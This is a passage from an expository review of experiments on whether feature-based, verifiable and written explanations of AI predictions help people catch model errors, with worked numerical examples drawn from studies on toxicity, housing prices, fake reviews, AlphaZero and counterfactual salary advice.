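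The closest attempt to repeat the original comparison, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), rebuilt both tasks and gave them to 14 language models instead of people. On the income task, it tested whether each language model's scores followed the human order, with examples best, no help second and features last. All 14 rank correlations were positive, and eight had confidence intervals entirely above zero. On the biographies task, the language models did so well without help that there was little room for improvement.

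Agreement on the income task is weak evidence because there were only three conditions to rank, and half of all possible orders would give a positive correlation. The human scores for no help and for features also differed by only half a percentage point, too little to show which was better. Like the original experiment, this version had no condition with predictions alone, and its examples included true labels. It therefore can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction, or the effect of the examples from that of their labels.

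## When judging feature relevance misleads

In Valerie Chen et al.'s experiment, people who saw feature displays missed most of the model's errors. Such failures can have different causes. Suppose a reader doubts some predictions because the explanation shows a feature that she thinks shouldn't matter. Let c be the share of the model's wrong predictions that she doubts, and d the share of its right ones. Her doubts help her find errors only if c is larger than d. In the earlier example, the model relied on age for 30 people out of 100, and she doubted 12 of its 19 wrong predictions (c = 63%) and 18 of its 81 right ones (d = 22%).

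This can fail in several ways. She may have no belief that bears on the flaw, so she doubts almost nothing. She may have such a belief, but the model may be right just as often when it contradicts her belief, so c equals d. Or her belief could separate many of the errors from the correct predictions, but she doesn't apply it. The researchers did not design the experiments below around these conditions, and some results fit more than one.

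### Flaws that people have no reason to look for

An engineer checking a model that assesses knee arthritis would know that a hospital's name tag on an X-ray is irrelevant to the knee's condition, but she may not think to check whether the model relies on the tag if nobody has told her that it does. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would alert someone in her position to the problem.

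The researchers created the flaws themselves by adding an irrelevant signal to the training images of one class. For example, they put a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The other signals were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To test a model, they added the signal to images that it had placed in other classes. If this switched the model's answer to the signal's class more than 85% of the time, they counted the model as flawed. If it did so less than 10% of the time for every signal and class, they counted the model as sound.

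In the experiment with people, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some saw only predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad produces a heatmap by averaging the model's sensitivity to each pixel over many noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how strongly the score for a class responds to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that someone has illustrated with example images. The third method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on irrelevant signals and did not warn the other.

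| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group's median rating for the flawed model fell below 3, the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when people don't know about the signal. That seems slightly too strong, because all three explanations significantly lowered the ratings of the flawed model, and people with heatmaps or concepts still gave the sound model a 4. The explanations seem to have made people uneasy about the flawed model without giving them enough reason to reject it.

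People here lack a relevant intuition, or at least a suspicion specific enough to use. To see from a heatmap that the model relies on a tag, a reader has to look at an image with a tag and at the class that goes with it. The students who distrusted the husky classifier had an easier task because their photographs included examples of the flaw and they already knew about misleading correlations.

Even among people who were warned, only those who saw concepts gave the flawed model a median rating below 3. Someone has to choose which concepts TCAV tests, so it is more useful for checking a suspected flaw than for finding an unsuspected one. Heatmaps also have trouble with signals that don't look like an object. When models relied on the blurred background of hand X-rays, the heatmaps scored at most 0.21 for similarity to a map marking only the blur, where 1 is a perfect match.

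A person who suspects the right signal can still be misled if the explanation misrepresents the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested models that relied on a tag in the images and models that ignored it. For both kinds, they measured how closely heatmaps of tagged images resembled a map that marks only the tag.

| Heatmap method | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, model ignores tag |
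|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

On the dog photographs, the heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it. An engineer who trusted the heatmaps would reject sound models along with flawed ones. Participants who saw heatmaps don't seem to have made this mistake, since they gave the sound model a median rating of 4.

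*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, concluding that some methods may be able to detect an unknown signal. But its score compares explanation methods, so it doesn't show whether people would notice anything. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests on ordinary hand X-rays without a tag, three of the four heatmap methods did give only weakly similar maps for flawed and sound models, by the researchers' own rule of thumb. But an engineer usually has one model to examine, and she can't tell that its heatmaps are unusual without a sound model to compare it with.

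### Wrong predictions that rest on sensible features

People who moderate online comments know what an insult looks like, so they have intuitions about relevance. *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) tested whether these intuitions help them overturn a model's mistakes. First, 108 people rated 96 comments from Wikipedia discussions, with 54 people rating each comment. Another 480 people then predicted what share of the raters had called each comment toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

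The researchers picked comments that their model often got wrong, to see whether people could correct it. The model was right on only 37.5% of them, so nobody could do well by copying its answers. The explanations highlighted the words and phrases that the model treated as toxic.

| Shown with the comment | Correct | Agreed with model | Toxicity rated too low | Toxicity rated too high | Seconds per comment |
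|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Seeing the prediction made people agree with the model about ten percentage points more often. They became more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Adding highlights changed neither their agreement nor their accuracy. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

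Carton and colleagues suggest that predicting how other people will react to potentially offensive words is harder than finding those words. Suppose a model predicts that nearly everyone will find a comment toxic because it contains a swear word, but only a third of people do. The explanation highlights the swear word, which is as relevant here as it would be if the prediction were correct. Someone who correctly judges the word relevant but checks nothing else will therefore accept both correct and incorrect predictions.

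Highlights also can't show what a model has missed. This model marked little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, so if it missed a veiled insult, people saw no odd highlight that could alert them to the error. The highlights made people less willing to accept predictions that a comment was toxic and more willing to accept predictions that it was harmless. Highlights shown without a prediction also led people to underestimate toxicity more often (35.3% versus 27.6%). Carton and colleagues think people focused on the marked text and neglected the rest. If so, part of the problem was that people didn't apply their knowledge of insults to the whole comment.

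One version of the highlights came from a much simpler classifier that always treats certain words as toxic. These highlights may not have matched the reasons for the displayed prediction. People who saw them were still right 51.8% of the time, which is not significantly different. As with the random highlights on hotel reviews, it seems to have mattered little whether the explanation described the model correctly.

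The only clear benefit of the highlights was that they saved about two seconds on comments shown with a prediction. But Carton and colleagues suggest that leaving explanations out can be better when time isn't short, because people then have to work through any disagreement with the model themselves.

*BiasX* (2023) supports the idea that people need to know what a comment implies more than which words matter. In an experiment with over 450 participants, short written statements of the prejudice a post implies helped people detect subtle toxicity. These statements explain the post's meaning, which highlighted words do not.

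### Improper features and indiscriminate doubts

People may also reject a prediction because the model used a feature they find improper. In the experiment on professors and teachers, people who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI more often but no more accurately. The study's design largely explains why. Schoeffer and colleagues chose 14 biographies, and for 12 of them the AI's prediction matched a gender stereotype by classifying a woman as a teacher or a man as a professor. Six of these 12 predictions were right and six were wrong. The other two predictions went against the stereotype, and both were right.

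In the group that saw gendered words, all 14 predictions relied on such words. Someone who objects to these words has the same reason to doubt every prediction, so c equals d. If she also suspects stereotypes and reverses the 12 predictions that match one, she corrects six errors but introduces six new ones. She scores 8 out of 14, the same as if she had always followed the AI.

The experiment does show that people act on such objections. Those who rated the AI as least fair overrode 52% of its predictions on average, and those who rated it as most fair overrode 31%. In the group that saw gendered words, overrides of right and wrong predictions rose at about the same rate as the ratings fell. (People gave these ratings after finishing the task, so some may have called the AI unfair because they had already disagreed with it so often.)

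But the experiment can't show whether objecting to gendered words would help people find errors in a model that uses gender for some predictions and job-related words for others. Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real models may mix the two.

Explanations that showed job-related words caused a different problem. Compared with people who saw no explanation, people who saw these words corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men and overrode more of its correct predictions about women. In all the mistakes about men, the AI had classified a teacher as a professor. Words such as "faculty" may have made these wrong predictions look well founded, as a highlighted insult can, but this would not explain why people overrode more correct predictions about women.

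### Detail that hides an obvious oddity

Most people can see that three bathrooms are too many for a 726-square-foot, one-bedroom flat, and that the third probably adds little to its price. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) found that people were less likely to act on this knowledge when they could see how the model worked.

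In four experiments, about 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a simple model that added up a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some people saw these amounts (a *clear* model), while others saw only the features used and the predicted price (a *black box*). The model used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. For nearly all the flats, the researchers made sure that every version predicted the same price, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from the presentation.

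In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear model with two features guessed its predictions best. Their average error was $129,000 lower than the worst group's. This is the gain that Theorem 1 allows, but it did not lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have improved their estimates.

Understanding the model better seems to have done harm on the flat with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted a price of $1.5 million for this flat. People who saw a clear model stayed closer to that price than people who saw a black box. Those who saw the clear two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average. The second experiment repeated the task with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, with the same result. The model predicted $150,000, and people who saw the clear two-feature model estimated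 $146,000.

The researchers invented this flat, so it had no true price, but the model almost certainly overvalued it. Another unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real. In both experiments, people who saw a clear model made larger errors on the real flat than people who saw a black box, and people without any model made the smallest errors.

Judging relevance would not have helped with either flat, because bathrooms and floor area obviously affect the price. People needed an intuition about the mechanism, that an extra bathroom adds less to the price when there is hardly room for it. Those shown a clear model could even see the figure that this belief contradicts.

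The third experiment suggests that people had the belief but didn't use it. About 1,000 people estimated the price of every flat before they saw the model, and could then revise their estimates. This time, people with clear models did no worse on the unusual flats. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two explanations. The numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the flat itself, and this distraction would matter less once they had already looked at the flat carefully. Or people in the earlier experiments may have stuck too closely to their own guesses of the model's prediction. When the model was clear, those guesses were closer to its prediction and therefore too high.

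The fourth experiment had 800 participants and no guessing step. Those who saw a clear model again corrected its mistakes less than those who saw a black box, so sticking to their guesses can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a message in red saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With this message, people moved further from the model's price, and the difference between the clear model and the black box was no longer significant.

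The message contained no information about the model and only pointed to something already on the screen. That fits the idea that people had failed to apply what they knew. It doesn't prove that too much detail was the cause, since the message might have helped no matter why people hadn't noticed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not record what people looked at or thought about.

Developers could produce similar warnings without knowing any true prices, because they can find rare combinations of features in unlabelled data. But these warnings would miss the model's errors on ordinary cases, and could flag unusual cases that the model gets right.

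People can also notice a conflict between an explanation and their intuition and still not act on it. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that people often find it easier to explain such a conflict away. Fok and Weld don't test this directly, but some of Valerie Chen et al.'s participants followed the model despite disagreeing with its explanation.

### Fraud analysts and reviewers of scientific papers

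None of the explanations tested with fraud analysts at the company Feedzai improved their decisions, Valerie Chen and Talwalkar (2023) report in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*. Most of the participants so far had no professional knowledge of the task, and experts might have made better use of explanations. The analysts judged real online purchases that the researchers knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. Sometimes they saw only the model's score, and sometimes they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter.

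It's hard to say which condition failed. Fraud analysts surely have relevant intuitions, but they may already have used them on the transaction itself, or the model's errors may have looked as reasonable as its correct predictions. A later test replaced the analysts with machine learning models trained to predict the correct answer from the information an analyst would see. According to Valerie Chen and Talwalkar, its results agreed with those from the analysts. Inattention is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, because these models can't get tired or overlook part of a display.

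The researchers' other example is matching papers with suitable reviewers at scientific conferences. A model scores the candidates, and a person with little time chooses from a shortlist. They tested explanations on a simplified version of this task, in which people matched a short summary to one of several articles. Most people who saw highlights from standard explanation methods thought they were helpful. The highlights also made people more confident, but their choices were significantly worse than those of people who saw only the model's score.

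In one example, only the correct article mentioned rising river levels. SHAP's highlights didn't clearly mark that phrase, so readers could judge every highlighted phrase relevant and still miss the one that decided the answer. An unmarked insult was similarly easy to overlook in the toxicity experiment. A method that marked the passages most similar to the summary led to better choices than either the score alone or the standard explanations. Valerie Chen and Talwalkar stress that this method doesn't explain the model at all.

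### Newer evidence and better models

These results are typical of the older research. Fok and Weld list 18 decision tasks from earlier studies in which people saw feature-based explanations. In 17 of them, people working with the AI did no better than whichever of the two did better alone. In the other, the review task of Bansal and colleagues, they did better with or without the explanations.

More recent evidence is a little more favourable. In Haag's 2026 synthesis, feature-based explanations slightly improved task performance on average, but the improvement doesn't show whether people caught more errors or followed a good model more often.

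*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (November 2026) tested explanations based on a criterion of fairness in an experiment on parole decisions. The researchers balanced the AI's advice and the explanations so that people could not gain anything from the explanations alone. Decisions improved slightly, but people's tendency to defer to the AI did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that people moved towards the values built into the explanations. If so, the benefit depends on whether the designers chose good values, and it can occur without people noticing that a prediction is wrong.

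Better models make it harder to profit from doubts about relevance, even for someone whose intuitions stay as good as before. If a model is wrong in a share e of all cases, the share of her doubts that fall on wrong predictions is

ce / (ce + d(1 − e)).

For the model that was wrong about 19 people out of 100, c = 63% and d = 22%, so 40% of her doubts would fall on wrong predictions. If the model were wrong about only 4 people out of 100 and c and d stayed the same, about 11% of her doubts would fall on wrong predictions and the other 89% on correct ones. If she judged the doubtful cases herself, she would then have to be right more than 89% of the time to improve on the model, compared with 60% before.

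## Explanations that carry information about the task

A person may doubt a prediction because of the feature behind it, but an ordinary display doesn't show how often the model is right when it relies on that feature. Developers can often measure this on held-out cases whose answers they know. If they add this information to an explanation, the explanation no longer comes from the model alone, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to it.

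### Error rates for each feature

In the earlier example, a reader who thought that age shouldn't matter could judge for herself, with 70% accuracy, the 30 cases where the model relied on it. This helped only if the model was less accurate than she was on those cases. Now suppose each display includes the model's accuracy on past cases where age was decisive. She should judge the case herself if that figure is 60% and accept the prediction if it is 81%. She still needs a fair idea of her own accuracy to make this choice, but she no longer needs an opinion about age.

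Chacha Chen et al. suggest telling people who are trying to spot fake hotel reviews how accurate the model is when a particular word is important to its prediction. In their made-up example, the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. Such a figure would seldom change anyone's answer on this task, because people who get about half the reviews right without help should follow the model whenever it is more accurate than that, whichever word it used. A low figure could still help them choose which reviews to investigate further.

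Such figures can also mislead. Lai and colleagues tested their model on 320 reviews. If "Chicago" were decisive in 20 of these and the model were right about 18, its 90% accuracy on those 20 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. If figures are calculated for hundreds of words, a few words will also look unreliable by chance.

The figure may not apply to new kinds of cases either. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" could be a specific point of comparison, and specific details are more typical of genuine reviews. To anticipate this problem, a reader needs to know why the word matters in the original data, which the figure alone doesn't explain.

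Similar past cases with their true labels provide a rougher version of the same information. When participants in Valerie Chen et al.'s study saw that the model had been wrong about both similar cases, they had, in effect, an estimate of its error rate on such cases from a sample of two.

### Answers that people can check

An error rate describes a group of cases, so it doesn't show whether a particular prediction is right. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help a person and a model together outperform either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the model's answer.

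In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI outputs whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit and, if so, highlights one. A person can follow the highlighted route to see whether it crosses a wall, instead of having to trust the AI or solve the maze herself. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of hard problems in computer science, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a solution can take exponentially long, but checking one takes a single pass over the connections.

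Suppose there are 100 mazes, half of them solvable, and the AI is right about 40 of each kind. It draws a real route for the 40 solvable mazes it gets right and misses the route in the other ten. It also claims a route for ten unsolvable mazes, where its line has to cross a wall. Someone who answers "yes" only when the AI's line is legal gets 90 mazes right. She catches all the false claims of a route but none of the missed routes, because the AI shows her nothing to check when it answers "no". Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. They add that an illegal line doesn't prove that no route exists, so she could go wrong on a solvable maze if the AI drew a bad line for it.

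When people can check every answer perfectly, even a poor model is useful. If the model's accuracy is a, the person's own accuracy is h, and their mistakes are unrelated, she can accept the model's right answers and do the other cases herself, for a score of

a + (1 − a)h.

Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right 10% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time working alone would reach 82% with the AI, and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%.

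As evidence, they list 29 tasks from published experiments. They classify the explanations in five of these as allowing verification, and all five tasks showed complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone. The five were trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive help from a language model. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no complementary performance. The remaining three showed it both with and without explanations.

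The pattern has no exceptions, but Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves, after the experiments' results had been published. The tasks also differ in many other ways, such as how good people already were at them.

### What people must know to check an answer

Fok and Weld accept that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a solution. Someone checking a route through a maze, for example, has to know that it can't cross a wall. An alien who thought the walls were decoration would learn only where the AI had drawn its line, not whether the maze has a solution, so the example is consistent with Theorem 2.

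In the maze task, however, the person knows exactly what makes an answer correct and lacks only the time or patience to find it. The task therefore differs from emulation tasks, whose answers people already know, and from the typical discovery task, where the rule itself is unclear. As Proposition 1 implies, an ideal reasoner would solve the maze at a glance and gain nothing from the highlighted route. The route helps real people because following a marked route is less work than searching for one.

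Psychologists have studied the same condition in groups of people. Laughlin and colleagues found that a group working on mathematical problems needed only one member with the correct answer, as long as that member could demonstrate it to the others. One requirement they give is that the members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise and accept a solution.

A reader may need little knowledge to check an AI's answer to a factual question. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader needs to understand the sentence and trust the encyclopedia. The sentence also contains the answer, so it provides information about f as well as the model. Highlights are less useful in Fok and Weld's example of a film review. The AI highlights praise for the special effects and calls the review positive,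 but the reviewer goes on to conclude that the film was terrible. The highlighted words are positive, so inspecting them doesn't reveal the mistake.

Many decisions depend on predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay. The outcome also depends partly on factors unknown to the person making the decision and absent from the model's data.

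Even a display that looks like a proof may not be one. Fok and Weld consider an AI that picks the closest of three exits from a maze. They expect that showing a route to the chosen exit wouldn't help, but that showing the shortest routes to all three would. The second claim is doubtful, because a legal route of 25 steps shows only that an exit is at most 25 steps away, and the AI may have missed a shorter route. The reader has to search the maze to rule that out, or else trust the AI.

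### Help without a check

Guo and colleagues reject the claim that explanations have to be verifiable. They argue that verifiability corresponds to usefulness only when an explanation directly reveals the unknown state. An explanation can also be useful in combination with the prediction and the features of the case. Their example is a statement of the model's accuracy that is the same for every case. It does not verify any prediction, but by showing that the model is unreliable, it can help people make better use of their own knowledge.

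A numerical example supports them. Suppose someone judges 100 cases. She feels sure about 50 of them and is right about 45 of these. She is unsure about the other 50 and is right about 28, so alone she scores 73. The model is right about 80% of the cases in each half. If she knows this, and has a good sense of her own accuracy, she can keep her answers when she is sure and follow the model when she isn't:

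45 + 40 = 85.

This is better than either could do alone, and she hasn't verified a single prediction.

Fok and Weld could accept this result. They note that people can achieve complementary performance by considering the details of a case, like a photographer who knows that automatic exposure fails on snow and overrides it there. They doubt that an account of how the model reached its answer will add much to such a strategy, and most of the experiments support this narrower claim. Lai and Tan's participants gained more from a statement of the model's accuracy than from any explanation, which supports Guo and colleagues' view that unverifiable information can help. But the participants still scored well below the model, so they did not achieve complementary performance.

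Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as an explanation. The claim that only verifiable explanations help is too strong as a general rule. It works better as a warning about heatmaps and feature weights, which seldom let people confirm an answer and don't include the model's track record.

### "Chicago" and beliefs that should change

So far, the person's beliefs about the task have stayed the same. Chacha Chen et al. also describe explanations that expand her intuitions. Their diagram shows this with an arrow from the explanation for one case to H at the next time step, meaning that she judges later cases with new knowledge.

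In one example, a model treats the word "Chicago" as a sign that a hotel review is fake. Most people don't see why. All the hotels in the dataset are in Chicago, and someone who is only imagining a stay there tends to name the city, while a real guest is more likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood.

Chacha Chen et al. also use "Chicago" to illustrate a relevance intuition, in which people recognise that the word shouldn't matter, so a prediction that relies on it may be more likely to be wrong. On this dataset, however, "Chicago" is a genuine clue, so a reader who distrusts the review classifier for using it is probably mistaken. The students who distrusted the husky classifier because of the snow were right, although both displays highlight something that looks irrelevant. To know whether to trust their intuition or the model, readers need correct answers or a convincing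 reason why the feature would matter.

Lai and colleagues tried to supply the correct answers in advance through short tutorials. In some, people guessed whether each of ten reviews was fake, then saw its true label, the model's prediction, and the most important words in green (for genuine) or red (for fake). Other tutorials gave guidelines from scientific papers, for instance that fake reviews contain more superlatives and genuine ones more detail about the room's layout. The researchers ran three experiments with 480 people each.

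In the first, people judged 20 new reviews without any help. They did better after every kind of tutorial than after none, but still judged only about 60% of the reviews correctly, and the improvement was statistically significant only for the guidelines and for randomly chosen examples. A tutorial whose examples repeated important words at intervals, as language courses do, did no better than one with random examples. People liked the tutorials more than their scores justified, and as many as 90% of those who got both guidelines and examples called them useful.

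Interviews with 16 students suggest why the gains were small. All 12 who saw examples were confused about why the model treated certain words as signs of a fake review. Seven memorised words or matched patterns; one recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Some worked out the better rule that fake reviews lack specific details, while another student reasoned, wrongly, that nobody would bother to write more than five lines. Lai and colleagues conclude that tutorials should also explain why a feature matters, perhaps by asking people to propose theories and test them on the model.

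In the second experiment, everyone took the tutorial with guidelines and examples, and most then had help while judging the new reviews. Highlights whose colour showed whether a word pointed to "fake" or "genuine" raised accuracy to about 70%. Highlights in a single colour didn't significantly improve accuracy. Adding the model's predictions to the coloured highlights brought no significant further improvement.

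Of the 320 people who saw coloured highlights, 26 (8.1%) outscored the model on their 20 reviews. Lai and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign for people and AI working together. But with only 20 reviews each, about 7% to 10% of people who are right 70–72% of the time should by chance outscore a model with 86% accuracy, if their mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

The third experiment compared the linear model with BERT, a more accurate neural network (90.9% against 86.3%). People did better with explanations from the linear model, and tutorials helped with both. Explanations from a more accurate model therefore don't always help people more, perhaps because its patterns are harder to use.

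The tutorials also never showed the model making a mistake, because it happened to be right about all ten example reviews. People could learn from the true labels what fake reviews look like, but they had no chance to learn when to overrule the model.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Experts may be better able than beginners to learn from a model. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach four grandmasters new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player.

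An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), sets out the method in detail. It represents a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations. To find one, the researchers look for a vector v that meets a set of constraints defining the concept while keeping

‖v‖₁

as small as possible. This quantity is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and minimising it pushes most entries to zero, which strips out irrelevant information. Many of the concepts concern plans that unfold over several moves. The researchers kept only those that helped another AI agent that didn't know the concept, and that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

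They then turned each concept into chess puzzles. The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and part of its calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The reported percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
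| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero's plan was to move it two squares further first, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreat it to the natural square. The pawn's advance would weaken the position of Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn hadn't moved. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster agreed that the detour was clever. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson, and in two of four afterwards.

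All four players improved, but the evidence is weak. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle. No comparison group solved the final puzzles without the lesson, so the players may have improved because they had warmed up or because these puzzles were easier. Schut and colleagues also describe a player who found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in another puzzle on the same concept afterwards. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments and then chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

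A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the test directly measured how well the grandmasters could predict the model (g^H), the kind of gain that Theorem 1 allows. Their improvement on the test is also evidence that they got better at chess, because AlphaZero's moves are usually better than a grandmaster's. They didn't have to rely on AlphaZero's reputation alone, since they could play through its lines and judge the resulting positions. For them, the lesson was partly a check of the kind Fok and Weld describe, though it required far more knowledge than following a line through a maze.

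### Good predictors that aren't causes

People can also learn something false from an explanation in a way that the functions f, g and z don't capture. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, including his education, whether he had an office plant and whether he rented a penthouse.

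The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. The first group was told nothing about an AI. The second was told that an AI had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third was told the same and also saw a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary.

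People who saw the counterfactuals recommended action more strongly than people who saw only the prediction (p < 0.001), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they thought the factors predicted salary (p = 0.36). So the counterfactuals seem to have affected beliefs about causes in particular. The effect was not significant for education or employment sector (public or private), which people already thought affected pay.

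A second experiment, with 271 people, found the same result. It also tested a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor linked to higher pay may not cause it. People who saw the note with the counterfactuals gave weaker recommendations than people who saw the counterfactuals alone (p = 0.01). Their recommendations were about as weak as those of people who saw only a prediction. A short warning may therefore prevent much of the harm, at least when people read it just before they answer.

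The true rule, f, only has to link each input to its correct label, whether or not the input causes the label. Renting a penthouse could predict a high salary very well, because people with high salaries can afford one. Someone who learned this from an explanation would have a better f^H but might still give Tom ruinous advice. Mistaking a predictor for a cause is most dangerous for the people counterfactual explanations are supposed to help most, such as rejected loan applicants who want to know what to change.

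AlphaZero's lessons carry less of this risk because the program learned the consequences of moves by playing them. A classifier fitted to past records learns only which features and labels occur together.

### Written reasons from language models

A language model can write out an argument for its answer, and the argument may contain a mistake that readers can find. Suppose a lender approves loans only if repayments total less than £4,000 a year. A model approves an application because 12 payments of £350 make £3,900. Anyone who checks the multiplication will get £4,200 and see that the application should have been rejected. Theorem 2 assumes that the model's answer is the best it can give, but this model might get the multiplication right on a second attempt.

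Apart from the lender's rule, the reader needs to know only arithmetic. Chacha Chen et al. would not count arithmetic or the ability to notice that two sentences contradict each other as task-specific intuition, because both are equally useful for other tasks. Written reasons therefore make it easier for people who know little about a task to find faults.

A flawed argument can still reach the right answer, though. If the question is whether the applicant will repay the loan, the wrong sum is a reason to doubt the prediction, but the prediction may still be right. To know how much to doubt a prediction because of such an error, a reader would need to know how often these errors accompany wrong answers, which is again information about z.

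Putting an argument into words does not by itself make it checkable. Seven of the 29 tasks in Fok and Weld's list came with written reasons or quoted evidence. Four of these, including the two with interactive help, showed complementary performance, meaning that people working with the AI did better than either did alone. Written reasons did not produce it for predicting stock prices or for answering questions about a long document. Expert explanations of logic problems did accompany complementary performance, but people also achieved it without the explanations. Interactive help may work better because people can question a doubtful step, though two experiments are too few to be sure. Fok and Weld also warn that interaction takes more time and can reinforce people's biases.

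The main danger is that a fluent argument persuades people when it is wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly. A reader without its reasons would correct five of its mistakes, for a score of 85. When she sees the reasons, she spots a slip in 12 of them, eight for wrong answers and four for right ones. She answers those 12 questions herself with 70% accuracy, and so gets 8.4 of them right instead of the model's four. If the five mistakes she would have corrected anyway are among the other 88 answers, she could now score

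85 + 4.4 = 89.4.

But she found nothing wrong with the arguments for those 88 answers. If they persuade her to accept the five mistakes after all, her score falls to 84.4, slightly below what she would have scored without seeing any arguments.

Both effects appeared in experiments described earlier. Contradictory details made Kim and colleagues' participants rely less on a language model's wrong answers, while persuasive explanations in another experiment made people rely on the AI more, often when it was wrong. Chacha Chen et al. warn that designers who understand people's intuitions could use them to make people follow a model whether or not it is right, and so spread any bias it has.

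One possible safeguard is to have the AI present evidence for and against several answers instead of defending one, so that readers have to decide for themselves. Fok and Weld mention this approach and the time and effort it takes. It may not help, though. When Bansal and colleagues highlighted words for both labels in beer reviews, people did slightly worse.

A model's written reasons also may not describe how it reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that this matters little for a single decision. People often find an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and a sound justification is still useful. In the loan example, the reader can correct the sum whether or not the model used it. But someone who wants to predict the model's next mistake needs to understand g, and an invented justification could mislead her about it.

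Chacha Chen et al. developed their framework for classification, and they write that extending the ideas of a model decision boundary and model error to generated text will take substantial further work. A question like "will this person repay?" has one correct label, but a request for a summary has many acceptable answers, so f no longer gives a single one. Error is also no longer just 0 or 1, since a summary can contain nine true statements and one false one. Treating each statement as a separate true-or-false prediction would miss anything important the summary leaves out. When a model writes its reasons and its answer as one text, it isn't obvious where the prediction ends and the explanation begins, so it is hard to say what the explanation adds.
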